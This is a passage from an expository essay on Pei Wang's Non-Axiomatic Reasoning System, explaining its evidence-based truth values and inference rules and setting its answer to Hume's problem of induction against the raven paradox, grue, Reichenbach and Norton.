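Expectation is less extreme than frequency when there is little evidence. After a single black raven, the frequency is 1 but the expectation is 0.75. With $k=2$, the expectation after 100 black ravens would be 101/102, the same value that Laplace's rule of succession gives.

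A confidence of 0.990 means that new evidence will not move the frequency much. Wang rules out reading it as a 99% chance that ravens really are black. *Measurements of Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes from Temple University, explains that high confidence does not mean the frequency is "closer to the true probability", and Wang does not assume that a true probability exists.

Not every truth value comes from a literal count. A user may type in ⟨0.75, 0.80⟩, which with $k=1$ means that the belief is as strong as if four ideal tests had produced three successes. Wang compares this to calling a cord three metres long without having laid three metre-sticks along it. Wang's 1993 conference paper, *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, already contains both formulas, with $k=2$, and *DriftScript* (2026), a paper on a programming language for NARS agents, still uses frequency, confidence and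 expectation.

### Three arrangements of a shared term

NARS derives new statements by combining two beliefs that share a term. The position of the shared term determines the kind of inference. Wang took this idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | Shared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | bird → swimmer, goose → bird | goose → swimmer | "bird", the middle of a chain |
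| Induction | swan → swimmer, swan → bird | bird → swimmer | "swan", an instance of both |
| Abduction | bird → swimmer, dolphin → swimmer | dolphin → bird | "swimmer", a category of both |

The abductive conclusion is false. In abduction, NARS guesses that one thing may be a kind of another because the two have something in common, and it needs a way to give such a guess very little weight.

In *Inference Rules*, a later chapter of the same book, Wang points out that this arrangement has the advantage of generating and evaluating a hypothesis in the same step. Rudolf Carnap and Karl Popper disagreed about induction in general, but both thought that logic could only assess a hypothesis after someone's intuition had supplied it. In NARS, two beliefs about swans are enough to produce "birds are swimmers" and its converse, "swimmers are birds". This differs from probability theory, where evidence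 bears on every proposition at once without singling any out. However, a single inference step in NARS can only connect terms that its premises already contain.

### Swans, robins and dolphins

Wang derives the truth value of an inductive conclusion, such as "birds are swimmers", from extreme cases. Let $f_1$ and $c_1$ be the frequency and confidence of the premise "this animal is a swimmer", and $f_2$ and $c_2$ those of the premise "this animal is a bird". Suppose first that every number is either 0 or 1.

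| Animal | Bird ($f_2$) | Swimmer ($f_1$) | Evidence for "birds are swimmers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan | 1 | 1 | one positive unit |
| Robin | 1 | 0 | one negative unit |
| Dolphin | 0 | 1 | none |

If $c_1$ or $c_2$ is 0, the system doesn't know whether the animal swims or doesn't know whether it is a bird, and again there is no evidence. So an animal supplies a unit of evidence only if it is a bird and the system has full knowledge on both points. The unit is positive if the animal swims and negative if it doesn't.

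To cover values between 0 and 1, Wang replaces "and" with multiplication, which gives the same answers at the extremes:

$$f=f_1,\qquad w=f_2c_1c_2,\qquad c=\frac{f_2c_1c_2}{f_2c_1c_2+k}.$$

Multiplication is one of many functions that agree with "and" at 0 and 1. Wang chose it because it is simple, continuous and strictly increasing, and because it suits quantities whose values do not constrain one another. He acknowledges that this is not a proof and that he has changed some of the functions over the years.

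Deduction is an example. In the 2001 paper, full confidence in "birds are not swimmers" and "geese are birds" led to full confidence in "geese are not swimmers". Under the later rule,

$$f=f_1f_2,\qquad c=f_1c_1f_2c_2,$$

the same premises give a conclusion with confidence 0, which is no conclusion at all. To reach the negative result, NARS now has to start from a positive belief in the negated statement. So even the extreme cases involved some choice. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), a comparison with a rival system of uncertain logic, remarks that setting $f=f_1$ is drastically different from anything that Bayesian reasoning would produce.

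### Why one example is never enough

A single induction yields at most one unit of evidence, because $f_2$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are each at most 1. Its confidence therefore cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{1+k},$$

which is 0.5 when $k=1$. Abduction has the same ceiling. In deduction there is no $k$ in the formula, and if both premises had a truth value of ⟨1, 1⟩, the conclusion would have it too.

The difference arises because Wang defines inheritance as transitive, so a deduction adds no doubt beyond the doubt in its premises. An induction from swans to birds adds doubt however certain the facts about swans are, because other birds may be different. In practice, no belief drawn from experience reaches a confidence of 1, so a deduction's confidence can approach 1 but not reach it.

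The evidence here is the term "swan" as a whole, which counts at most once, however many swans there are. A million swans could make the system very sure that swans swim, but the confidence of this one induction would still not exceed 0.5.

The choice of $k$ also sets the balance between kinds of inference. With $k=10$, a single induction can reach a confidence of only 1/11, or about 0.09, so the system relies much more on deduction. Wang calls $k$ a personality parameter and thinks no value is best in general.

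One of his examples shows the rules working together. Every input has a confidence of 0.9, and $k=1$.

1. Swans are birds that swim. Induction gives "birds are swimmers" $0.9\times0.9=0.81$ units of positive evidence, for a truth value of ⟨1, 0.45⟩.
2. Seagulls are also birds that swim, which gives another 0.81 positive units. Together the two make ⟨1, 0.62⟩.
3. Robins are birds that don't swim, which gives 0.81 negative units. The belief becomes ⟨0.67, 0.71⟩.
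4. Geese are birds, so deduction gives "geese are swimmers" a truth value of ⟨0.67, 0.43⟩.
5. Dolphins swim, so abduction gives "dolphins are birds" a truth value of ⟨1, 0.30⟩.

The 0.67 for geese comes from two kinds of bird that swim and one that doesn't. It doesn't mean that 67% of geese can swim, because the example includes no observations of geese in water.

The dolphin result has an expectation of 0.65, so with nothing else to go on, NARS would lean towards dolphins being birds. But this bad guess is easy to overturn because its confidence is low, with only about 0.43 units of evidence behind it. If someone tells the system that dolphins are not birds, with the usual confidence of 0.9, that statement carries nine units, and the frequency drops from 1 to about 0.05.

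### Adding evidence without counting it twice

Steps 2 and 3 use revision, the rule that pools evidence about the same statement. It is ordinary addition:

$$w^+=w_1^++w_2^+,\qquad w=w_1+w_2.$$

Suppose one notebook records ten ravens, nine of them black, and another records four ravens, three of them black. Together they record twelve black ravens out of fourteen. The frequencies of 0.90 and 0.75 combine into 0.86, which is closer to the frequency from the notebook with more ravens. The confidences of 0.91 and 0.80 become 0.93. Confidence always rises in revision, even when the two frequencies differ, because the pooled belief rests on more evidence than either original belief.

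Adding evidence from two sources only makes sense if they record different observations. If NARS used "birds are swimmers" to support a belief about geese, and then used that belief to support "birds are swimmers", each round would raise its confidence without a new observation. To prevent this, NARS gives every input a serial number, and each conclusion inherits the numbers of its premises. Revision combines two beliefs only if they have no number in common. Otherwise, NARS keeps the more confident one.

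A finite system can't let these lists grow forever, so NARS cuts them off at a fixed length. If the limit is four, and NARS combines a belief whose list is 1, 2, 3, 4 with one whose list is 5, 6, 7, 8, it interleaves the two lists and keeps 1, 5, 2, 6. Sighting 3 is still part of the evidence but is no longer on the list. If another belief about the same statement rests on sighting 3, revision will count that sighting again. Wang accepts this as unavoidable with limited memory and adds that people make the same mistake.

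Serial numbers also don't stop NARS from counting the same evidence again when it is repeated in the input. *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010) treats each occurrence of an input sentence as separate evidence. If a friend copies the birdwatcher's record of 100 black ravens and reports it to NARS ten times, the system will have 1,000 units of evidence from 100 sightings. NARS could learn that this friend repeats things, but the revision rule alone can't detect the repetition.

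### Ravens and green shirts

In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel found a puzzle about what counts as evidence for "all ravens are black". In predicate logic, this means that for any object, if it is a raven, then it is black, which is equivalent to saying that anything that isn't black isn't a raven. A green shirt is neither black nor a raven, so it seems to confirm the second version. If equivalent statements have the same evidence, the shirt must also confirm that all ravens are black. By the same reasoning, it confirms that all ravens are white, since it isn't white either.

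The computer scientist Allen Downey notes in *The Raven Paradox* that there is still no resolution that everyone accepts. NARS avoids the puzzle because the two statements have different evidence. For this purpose, Wang writes "ravens are black" as a conditional, "if something is a raven, it is black", which concerns only instances and leaves out the evidence from general properties.

| Observation | "Ravens are black" | "Non-black things are non-ravens" |
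|---|---|---|
| Black raven | positive | irrelevant |
| White raven | negative | negative |
| Green shirt | irrelevant | positive |
| Black shirt | irrelevant | irrelevant |

The statements "ravens are black" and "non-black things are not ravens" share only one kind of evidence, white ravens, which count against both. Predicate logic treats the statements as equivalent because a universal statement is true as long as it has no counterexample. In NARS, a truth value also depends on positive evidence, which differs between the two statements, so they are not equivalent.

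NARS has a rule for deriving "non-black things are non-ravens" from "ravens are black", but the rule carries over only negative evidence and gives it less weight. If 90 of 100 ravens were black, the derived statement would have a frequency of 0 and a confidence of only 0.09. If all 100 were black, the rule would provide no evidence about the derived statement.

This fits the intuition about shirts but seems wrong in some cases. If an aviary has ten birds, three of them not black, and someone checks those three and finds no ravens, that proves every raven in the aviary is black. For NARS, the three birds would be positive evidence only for "non-black things are non-ravens", and the rule would transfer none of that evidence to "ravens are black".

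Wang would presumably answer that these are different claims. The aviary check settles a universal statement about a closed collection. In NARS, "Ravens are black" summarises the colours of the ravens the system has observed, and it has not looked at any ravens in the aviary. Wang makes a similar point against Popper, who held that observations can refute a general theory but never verify it, which is right if the theory covers every raven in the universe. But people keep using generalisations that have known exceptions, and Wang argues that black ravens count in favour of such a generalisation just as white ones count against it.

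### When the ravens change colour

After seeing 100 black ravens, the birdwatcher moves to the island, where every raven is white. With $k=1$, the belief that ravens are black changes as follows.

| Ravens so far | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 black | 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| then 1 white | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| then 10 white | 0.909 | 0.991 | 0.905 |
| then 100 white | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
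| then 900 white | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

Revision ignores the order of evidence, so the truth value is the same whether the last 100 ravens were all white or black and white ravens alternated throughout. A person who had just seen 100 white ravens in a row would probably not give black and white equal odds for the next one. In the toy example of Solomonoff prediction, the mixture recovered after a single white raven because one of its four programs described exactly that switch from black to white.

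Meanwhile the confidence has risen from 0.990 to 0.995, even though the belief has become useless for predicting the next raven. The arithmetic is correct, because there are now 200 sightings instead of 100 and one more will move the frequency even less. Confidence measures this resistance to change, not whether the environment has stayed the same. In a changing environment, a large store of old evidence makes the system slower to adapt.

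The frequency doesn't have to settle on a value either. Suppose the ravens come in runs that double in length: one black, two white, four black, eight white and so on. The frequency then swings between about one third and two thirds forever, while confidence climbs towards 1. The frequency interval doesn't contradict this, since it covers only the next $k$ units. After the first hundred ravens, the interval ran from 0.990 to 1, and the frequency fell below it at the second white raven.

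### Beliefs with a date

NARS can also attach times to its beliefs. Wang defines an event as a statement whose truth value holds for a certain period, such as "the raven on the gate is white" at noon. The system stores a clock reading with each event, because words like "now" and "yesterday" go out of date.

When NARS uses a belief about time $t_1$ to judge what is true at time $t_2$, it is supposed to reduce the confidence. The 2010 specification multiplies it by

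$$d=1-\frac{|t_1-t_2|}{|t-t_1|+|t-t_2|},$$

where $t$ is the time at which the system makes the judgment. For two moments in the past, this works like perspective. On day 3, applying a belief about day 1 to day 2 keeps two thirds of its confidence. On day 100, the two days look almost the same, and the belief keeps 99.5%.

However, the formula fails for prediction. If $t_1$ is in the past and $t_2$ is the present or the future, the distance from $t_1$ to $t_2$ equals the sum of the two distances in the denominator, so $d=0$. A white raven seen one second ago would then provide no evidence about ravens now. Wang writes just before the formula that a truth value can also serve for nearby moments, so the printed formula cannot be doing what he intended. Temple University's *Prediction and Explanation*, a page from Wang's course, refers students to the 2025 edition of his book on the logic for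 this topic, so the specification is no longer the latest account.

The specification includes another way to use past observations to predict the future, which Temple University's *NARS as an AGI* calls eternalization. NARS treats what was true at one moment as evidence for a timeless statement. The frequency stays the same, and the confidence falls from $c_0$ to $c_0/(c_0+k)$, which has the same upper limit as induction, 0.5 when $k=1$. This doesn't help in the island example, because if each of the 200 sightings has a confidence of 0.9, they add up to 180 units of timeless evidence, half for black and half for white, and the frequency is again 0.5.

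If the discount grew steadily with age, the system would respond much faster. Suppose, for illustration, that each sighting starts with a confidence of 0.5 and loses half of that with every ten ravens that follow. The white ravens would then outweigh the black ones after eight sightings on the island, and after 100 the frequency of black would be below 0.001. But confidence could never rise much above 0.90, even if ravens had been black for a thousand years. The right rate depends on how quickly the world changes, which the system doesn't know in advance.

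NARS can also recover the order of events by learning which events follow which. When one event comes right before another, the induction rule produces a statement that the first leads to the second. On the island, a white raven has followed a white raven every time. Neighbouring pairs share a sighting, so revision can't pool them all, but it can pool 49 pairs that have no sighting in common, even without the latest raven. If each sighting has a confidence of 0.9, these pairs give "after a white raven comes a white raven" a truth value of ⟨1, 0.98⟩. Deduction from the latest sighting then predicts that the next raven will be white, with an expectation of 0.94. If the colours had alternated, NARS would have learned in the same way to expect a change each time. This only works if NARS forms the belief, and when it is short of time it may combine other premises instead.

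## The argument that adaptation justifies induction

After observing a hundred black ravens, NARS gives "ravens are black" an expectation of 0.995 and predicts that the next raven will be black. The formulas summarise the past sightings correctly, but Hume asked why past sightings are a reason to expect anything. Wang answers in a few paragraphs of *Inference Rules*, which reduce to four steps.

1. In NARS, a truth value measures how far the system's experience supports a statement. It does not measure whether the statement matches a fact in the outside world.
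2. An inductive conclusion claims no more support than its premises provide. "Birds are swimmers" covers many more animals than swans, but if its only evidence comes from swans, its truth value reflects only that evidence.
3. No belief can guarantee success. Wang accepts Hume's argument on this point.
4. An adaptive system still has to act, and it must rely on its experience to survive, even though that experience may be biased or out of date. According to Wang, this is what "adaptation" means.

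He concludes that his definition of truth and the notion of adaptation together justify induction, along with all the other inference rules of NARS.

The argument does provide a standard for judging inferences. A rule is valid if the truth value of its conclusion correctly measures the evidence in its premises. With the usual input confidence of 0.9, a single induction from swans gives "birds are swimmers" a confidence of 0.45. A rule that gave it 0.99 on the same evidence, or that ignored the robins, would be invalid. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the future. Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that people who call a conclusion a mistake are comparing it with later experience. The conclusion may still have been logical when the system drew it.

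The validity of a system's rules does not imply that the next raven will be black, or even that it will probably be black. It also does not imply that the system will do better than one that guesses. Wang thinks that answers based on experience are better than arbitrary guesses, but *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) adds the condition that the environment is relatively stable.

### What "true" means to the system

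The usual way to define truth for a formal language is model-theoretic semantics, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski. A model describes some domain in a second language, and an interpretation links the words of the first language to the objects and relations in the model. A statement is true if it corresponds to a fact in the model. A valid rule of inference never leads from true premises to a false conclusion in any model. Induction fails this test because it can conclude that birds swim from the premises that swans are birds and swans swim, and there are models in which other birds don't swim.

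Wang argues that this standard is of no use to NARS. A model is complete, consistent and unchanging, whereas experience arrives bit by bit and may contradict itself. An observer who knows the facts can say that NARS strongly believes something false, but NARS has no such access. It finds that an earlier belief was false when the belief conflicts with others that rest on more experience, not by checking it directly against reality.

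Wang therefore defines truth by experience, an approach he calls experience-grounded semantics. He starts from an idealised experience, a finite set of statements such as "ravens are birds" and "birds are animals". A statement is true if it is in this set, follows from chaining members of the set together, or relates a term to itself. Frequency and confidence extend this definition to partial and conflicting evidence. Wang claims that any description of the world inside a system with insufficient knowledge must remain open to revision, but he does not deny that a world exists independently of the system.

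On this view, Hume and Popper showed only that an inductive logic with a model-theoretic semantics is impossible. That seems right, but a critic could reply that Wang has changed the meaning of "true" without answering Hume's question. P. F. Strawson's 1952 argument met a similar objection. He argued that being reasonable means proportioning belief to the evidence, so asking whether induction is reasonable is like asking whether a country's legal system is legal. The main objection, according to Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that following the accepted standards does not make a conclusion likely to be true. Strawson accepted that whether induction will keep working is a separate, factual question.

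Wang doesn't claim to answer the factual question either. He uses his first two steps to explain what an inductive conclusion means in NARS, and he admits in the third that such a conclusion may fail. The reason for acting on it has to come from the fourth step.

### A system that expects the reverse

A counterinductive system, which expects past patterns to reverse, also relies on experience. It could keep the same records as NARS but subtract NARS's expectation from 1. If NARS had an expectation of 0.995 that the next raven will be black, the counterinductive system would have 0.005.

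Neither the inductive nor the counterinductive system ignores evidence or overestimates how much it has. The counterinductive system changes its behaviour as its experience changes, so it isn't instinctive or erratic in Wang's sense. Having only experience to go on is no reason to prefer either system's interpretation of that experience.

The preference for induction comes from Wang's definition of an adaptive system as one that acts as if its future will resemble its past. This definition excludes counterinduction but doesn't show that it is worse than induction. We could define "contrary adaptation" in the same way and build a machine that fits the definition.

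It might help that NARS only acts on the assumption that the future will resemble the past and doesn't need to believe it. Hume traced people's predictions to habit, and in NARS the designer supplies the habit. As an explanation of what causes the predictions, Wang's answer is close to Hume's. It avoids circularity because NARS never tries to prove that nature is uniform.

A designer, though, can choose which habit to build in, and may reasonably ask for a reason. In his lecture notes *Rationality and Validity*, Wang argues that the best strategy is to act as if the future will be like the past. This works when the environment is fairly stable, and where adaptation is impossible, every other strategy would fail too. The argument isn't circular, because it covers both kinds of environment without assuming that the actual one is stable.

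The second kind is the problem. Suppose ravens alternate between black and white, starting with black. After every odd-numbered sighting, black is the more common colour so far, but the next raven is white. A system that goes by the overall frequency gets that prediction wrong every time, and its counterinductive twin gets it right. After an even number of sightings the colours are tied, so neither system has a preference. Some strategy therefore works in this environment, even though projecting the overall frequency fails.

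Wang has a good reply. NARS can also learn the order of events, including alternation, so it can adapt to an environment in which ravens alternate. But the reply depends on choosing the right pattern to project. "The future will be like the past" supports opposite predictions here, depending on whether it refers to the proportion of black ravens or to their order.

The same notes cite evolution as a reason to think that minds work well, at least compared with the alternatives available to evolution. Evolution may explain why people expect patterns to continue, since animals that did so survived. But the argument is circular as a justification for induction, because it takes a strategy's success in past environments as evidence about future ones.

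### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a sharper version of this problem in the 1950s. He defined "grue" to mean green if first observed before some date and blue otherwise. If that date is the start of 2030, every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue.

Suppose NARS has both terms and a record of 100 emeralds.

| | "Emeralds are green" | "Emeralds are grue" |
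|---|---|---|
| Positive evidence | 100 | 100 |
| Negative evidence | 0 | 0 |
| Truth value, $k=1$ | ⟨1, 0.990⟩ | ⟨1, 0.990⟩ |
| Colour of an emerald first seen in 2030 | green | blue |

Both beliefs summarise the same observations correctly, and both are valid by Wang's standard. They lead to incompatible predictions, so the standard doesn't settle which one to act on.

In practice NARS would probably never think of "grue" on its own. According to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the system builds a compound term when it encounters an instance of it, because it lacks the resources to build every possible combination. "Grue" combines "green and first seen before 2030" with "blue and first seen later". Nothing can be an instance of the second part until 2030, so nothing would prompt NARS to build it before then. This feature of the design is attractive because a method that considers every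 definable hypothesis needs some other way to limit the influence of the strange ones, such as the lower weight that Solomonoff prediction gives to longer programs.

However, NARS accepts input of any content, so a user could type in the word "grue". Even then, NARS would have some reason to prefer green. Suppose it is 90% confident, in the technical sense, that a certain stone is an emerald. One deduction gives "this stone is green" a confidence of $0.9\times0.990=0.89$. "This stone is grue" gets the same confidence, but NARS needs a further deduction to reach "this stone is blue". If it learned the meaning of "grue" from an ordinary input sentence with a confidence of 0.9, its confidence in "this stone is blue" is only 0.80. When two conflicting conclusions rest on the same evidence, NARS favours the one with higher confidence, so it would predict green.

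But this advantage depends on which words the system started with. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before 2030 and green otherwise. For a system that follows exactly the same rules as NARS but starts with "grue" and "bleen", green is the complicated term, because it means grue and first seen before 2030, or bleen and first seen later. That system would have no reason to form "green" before 2030. If a user supplied the word, the longer chain of deductions would now lead to green, and the system would predict blue.

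Only part of NARS's bias about the future comes from its rules. The rest comes from the terms in its input, which people and sensors supply. The choice of universal machine has a similar effect in Solomonoff prediction, because it determines which programs are short.

Wang holds that the terms are not arbitrary, because a term gets its meaning from its experienced relations with other terms, and systems that communicate gradually come to use their words in similar ways. This explains why NARS would talk about green things if its teachers do, but it gives no reason to expect that emeralds will stay green. Predictions made in the two vocabularies succeed equally often until 2030, so a system can't use feedback from experience to choose between them.

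If the first emerald observed in 2030 is green, NARS's expectation that emeralds are green stays at 0.995, while its expectation that they are grue falls to 0.985. NARS would then answer "green" when asked what colour emeralds are. A similar term that switches in 2031 would still fit every observation, but NARS would have to acquire that term too.

Some philosophers conclude from Goodman's example that no single principle of uniformity underlies all inductions, and that each induction relies on a more specific assumption about how the future will resemble the past. In NARS, part of that assumption comes from the terms the system uses.

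### Reichenbach's bet

Wang claims that no strategy works in an environment that can't be adapted to. This resembles a famous defence of induction by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In 1930 Reichenbach argued that people have no choice but to think in terms of probability. By 1938 he had a stronger argument, which compared induction to a medical operation. A doctor may not know whether the operation will save a patient, but may know that nothing else could.

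Reichenbach's argument concerns the proportion of some outcome in a long series, such as the proportion of black ravens. The "straight rule" takes the proportion observed so far as the estimate for the whole series. If the proportion approaches a limit, the estimate eventually gets and stays as close to that limit as anyone likes. If there is no limit, no method can find one. So the straight rule succeeds whenever success is possible. He didn't think this made any particular estimate likely to be true. He called each estimate a posit, which people treat as true in the way they place a bet.

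The frequency in NARS is the straight rule, as long as the system counts every raven once. Its expectation isn't quite the same, but the formulas for expectation and confidence imply that

$$e-f=\frac{k}{w+k}\left(\frac12-f\right).$$

The difference shrinks to zero as the evidence $w$ grows, so the expectation approaches the same limit. Reichenbach's argument gives NARS a modest conditional guarantee, but only for an idealised version with enough memory and time to count all its evidence. A real system under AIKR uses only part of its evidence, and that part may be unrepresentative.

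The formula also illustrates a problem that Reichenbach recognised. Any rule that adds a correction to the straight rule will also find the limit if the correction shrinks to zero. For example, a rule could predict white for the first million ravens, whatever their colour, and then switch to the observed proportion. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule because it was simpler to use and, he claimed, less risky. But real predictions have to work in the short run, which his guarantee doesn't cover.

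A method can also find a limit and still predict badly. If black and white ravens alternate, the straight rule correctly finds a limit of one half, which doesn't help predict the next raven. If they come in runs that double in length, the proportion never settles, so there is no limit for the straight rule to find. A short program could still predict every raven correctly. So "if any method works, induction will" is true of finding limits, Reichenbach's chosen aim, but not of prediction in general.

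Reichenbach considered the rival method of consulting a soothsayer who reliably predicts the future. He replied that people would need induction to learn from past predictions that the soothsayer was reliable. NARS can do this with its ordinary rules. If a gatekeeper on the island has correctly announced the colour of the next raven 100 times, NARS can form the belief "the gatekeeper's announcements are correct" with a confidence of 0.990 and use it to make its own predictions. However, the philosopher Brian Skyrms noted that Reichenbach's reply defends induction about methods and does not show that induction about ravens is the best method. Gerhard Schurz later developed Reichenbach's idea into a theorem about combining the predictions of rival methods.

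Reichenbach compared induction to casting a net in unexplored waters, where it is better to try than to be certain of catching nothing. The philosopher Marc Lange objects that this assumes casting the net has no downside. If a wrong prediction would do serious harm, it may be better not to predict. An axiomatic system can answer "I don't know", but Wang wants a non-axiomatic system always to attempt an answer with what it has. The system attaches a confidence to each answer, so whoever receives it can still decide that the evidence is too weak to act on.

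Unlike Reichenbach's version of the bet, Wang's is about whether a finite system will achieve its goals better, and it doesn't involve an infinite series. That makes his argument more relevant to real machines, but it also leaves it without a theorem. The terms "relatively stable" and "works" are too loose for anyone to prove that adaptation works in every relatively stable environment. He also can't mean that adaptation is the best strategy everywhere, because he recommends instinctive systems for constant environments. He is better read as defending adaptation where nobody has a ready-made solution.

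### Are there universal rules of induction?

The philosopher John Norton denies that any general rule could justify induction. His draft chapter, also called *The Problem of Induction* (Norton 2021), starts from a version of Hume's argument that applies to every universal rule of induction. If a rule justifies itself, the argument is circular. If a second rule justifies the first, the second needs a third, and so on without end. Using probabilities doesn't help, because the rule that support for a conclusion obeys the laws of probability also needs a justification.

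Norton responds by denying that there are universal rules of induction. In his "material theory", local facts justify inductions. John Stuart Mill was puzzled in the nineteenth century that a single case is sometimes enough to establish a generalisation, while in other areas a vast number of cases hardly helps. Norton's theory would explain this. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one sample of a pure metal can infer the melting point of every other sample, because of facts about metals. A birdwatcher who sees a hundred black ravens can infer less about ravens elsewhere, because colour can vary within a species.

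Critics reply that the local facts need support too, so the regress starts again. Norton answers that in a mature science, tracing this support back leads through other results, which support one another in many directions. A young science can adopt a hypothesis provisionally and look for evidence for it later. He accepts that some of this support is circular, but argues that the circles are usually harmless and that scientists correct the harmful ones in their ordinary work.

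NARS applies the same induction formula to metals and ravens, which seems to be the sort of thing Norton objects to. Induction from one case can never give a confidence above 0.5 when $k=1$, whatever the subject. But NARS can also hold beliefs about the subject, and these can support a more confident conclusion, much as Norton would expect. Suppose it has learned, with a confidence of 0.9, that if one sample of a pure metal melts at a certain temperature, then all samples do. Given one measurement, also with a confidence of 0.9, it can deduce the generalisation with a confidence of 0.81. Induction from a single sample would give at most 0.45 with the same input confidence.

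Another similarity is that *Inference Rules* denies that NARS is an "inductive machine" with one algorithm for turning evidence into general conclusions, and accepts Carnap's argument that no such machine is possible. NARS selects its premises as it runs, and an answer usually combines induction with other kinds of inference. A tentative induction that gains support through revision also resembles Norton's provisional hypothesis.

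Wang and Norton still disagree about the individual steps. Wang thinks a set of rules that doesn't change with experience can measure support in any field. If NARS made a thousand bad predictions about ravens in a row, it would revise its beliefs about ravens but keep its induction formula. By Wang's own classification, these rules are instinctive. Norton could fairly ask why one case should provide the same amount of support in every field where NARS has no relevant beliefs.

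Wang's account of rationality suggests a reply. *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, a draft textbook (Wang, 2012), describes adaptation as a principle of "relative rationality". A system should choose its actions according to its experience, to achieve its goals better when the environment is relatively stable. Its choices won't be absolutely optimal, since it could usually do better with more knowledge or time. Wang compares the idea to the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality". The future will probably differ from the past, but the system has only its past experience to guide it.

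*Rationality and Validity* adds that different kinds of system need different standards. A purely axiomatic system has all the knowledge and resources its problems require, so it makes sense to demand conclusions that cannot be wrong. A semi-axiomatic system is short of some of these but not others. A system that is short of all of them needs a standard it can meet, and Wang proposes that its conclusions be supported by the evidence it has been able to consult. So he could agree with Norton that no universal rule comes with a justification for expecting success, and still use universal rules to keep track of evidence.

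Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, also treats justification as relative. He argues that deduction can justify induction relative to one end, and that induction can justify deduction relative to another. Wang's standard is relative to a system's experience and resources, and his case for adopting it depends on the aim of doing better in a relatively stable environment.

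This position is coherent but more modest than the phrase "solution to Hume's problem" suggests. It gives designers a reason to build NARS if they expect the environment to be fairly stable. If they have no such expectation, they are left with the weaker argument that adaptation might work and there may be nothing better to try. The claim that there is nothing else to depend on gives no reason to prefer green to grue, or induction to its reverse. Those preferences come from the system's design and vocabulary.

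### The regularities that NARS relies on

NARS can run in any environment that sends it readable input, but it will only do well in some of them. It doesn't need the whole environment to follow a computable law. On the other hand, a computable law isn't enough, because a computable environment can change too quickly or too strangely for a small system to keep up. These are the weaker regularities that it does need:

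- The same terms keep turning up. Most inference steps need two beliefs with a term in common, so a stream of completely new words would leave NARS with very little to infer.
- Some patterns recur, perhaps with exceptions, before the system has to use them. Revision can then build up confidence.
- Change is slow compared with learning. If ravens switched colour every 50 sightings, their overall frequency would drift towards one half and be of little use, although NARS could still learn that each raven usually has the same colour as the last.
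- Things that belong to the same category tend to be alike in other ways. Otherwise, evidence about swans and robins would be no guide to geese.
- The system's terms pick out features that last. "Green" works better than "grue" only if emeralds stay green.
- The experience that NARS has time to consult is a fair guide to the cases it will face. A large but one-sided sample can make it confident and wrong.

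## Conflicting evidence and the dispute with Bayesian probability

Experience can also support contradictory predictions. In *Inference Rules*, Wang imagines a life insurer who has to predict whether a man called John Smith will live to 40, and whose only knowledge of survival rates comes from some personal files. There are 1,000 files on men, all of whom lived to 40. But Smith is also a white-collar worker, and there are $n$ files on male white-collar workers, all of whom died before 40.

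### How many files should change the prediction?

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Most theories of it give a narrower class priority over a wider class that contains it. Wang thinks this is right only if the narrower sample is big enough. If we had seen 1,000 men live long lives and a single white-collar worker die at 35, few people would conclude that Smith will die young. The narrowest possible class is no use, because usually nobody else shares all of Smith's known properties.

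NARS makes one prediction from each class by deduction. In this example, its confidence that Smith belongs to a class depends on how many of the class's defining properties he shares. He shares one with "man" and two with "male white-collar worker", so with $k=1$ the confidences are 1/2 and 2/3. Its confidence in what it believes about each class depends on the number of files. Deduction multiplies the two:

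$$c_{\text{lives}}=\frac12\cdot\frac{1000}{1001}\approx 0.4995,\qquad c_{\text{dies}}=\frac23\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| White-collar files | Confidence that Smith lives to 40 | Confidence that he dies earlier | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4995 | 0.333 | lives |
| 2 | 0.4995 | 0.444 | lives |
| 3 | 0.4995 | 0.500 | dies |
| 10 | 0.4995 | 0.606 | dies |

The last column follows from the choice rule. When two beliefs about the same statement share evidence, NARS uses the more confident one and ignores the other. Wang predicted that people would also switch before the thousandth file, though he had not run the experiment.

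NARS can't use revision here because both predictions rely on the fact that Smith is a man, and pooling them would count that fact twice. Ideally the system would merge the evidence and subtract the overlap. Wang argues in his 2001 paper that a system with limited resources can't keep track of how much each piece of evidence contributed, so it has to choose between the two predictions.

This makes the insurer's change of mind abrupt. The expectation that Smith will live to 40 is 0.75 with two white-collar files and 0.25 with three. A million files on men would not delay the switch, because the confidence from the wider class can never exceed 1/2. A larger $k$ would delay it, since the switch comes at about $k+2$ files. With $k=10$, the insurer would not switch until the twelfth file.

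NARS favors the narrower class so early only because Wang counts shared properties as evidence of membership. If a user instead told NARS, with the usual confidence of 0.9, that Smith is a man and a male white-collar worker, the two predictions would differ only in the number of files supporting them, and NARS would not switch until the 1,001st white-collar file. Wang also notes that a class has less influence if Smith is not a typical member. If his membership of the white-collar class had a frequency of 0.8, NARS would switch at 15 files under the later deduction rule, and below about 0.75 it would never switch.

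### Nixon, the Quaker Republican

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose NARS believes that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not. This puzzle, the Nixon diamond, comes from research on non-monotonic logics, which allow default conclusions to be withdrawn when there are exceptions. Such a logic may yield no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

Neither class contains the other, and NARS has no information connecting them. Wang therefore treats the two predictions as resting on separate evidence, and NARS pools them by revision. If every input has a confidence of 0.9, each deduction has a confidence of 0.81, which is equivalent to about 4.3 units of evidence. The pooled belief that Nixon was a pacifist then has a frequency of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.90. If the belief about Republicans had a confidence of only 0.6, the evidence against Nixon being a pacifist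 would amount to about 1.2 units, and the frequency would rise to 0.78.

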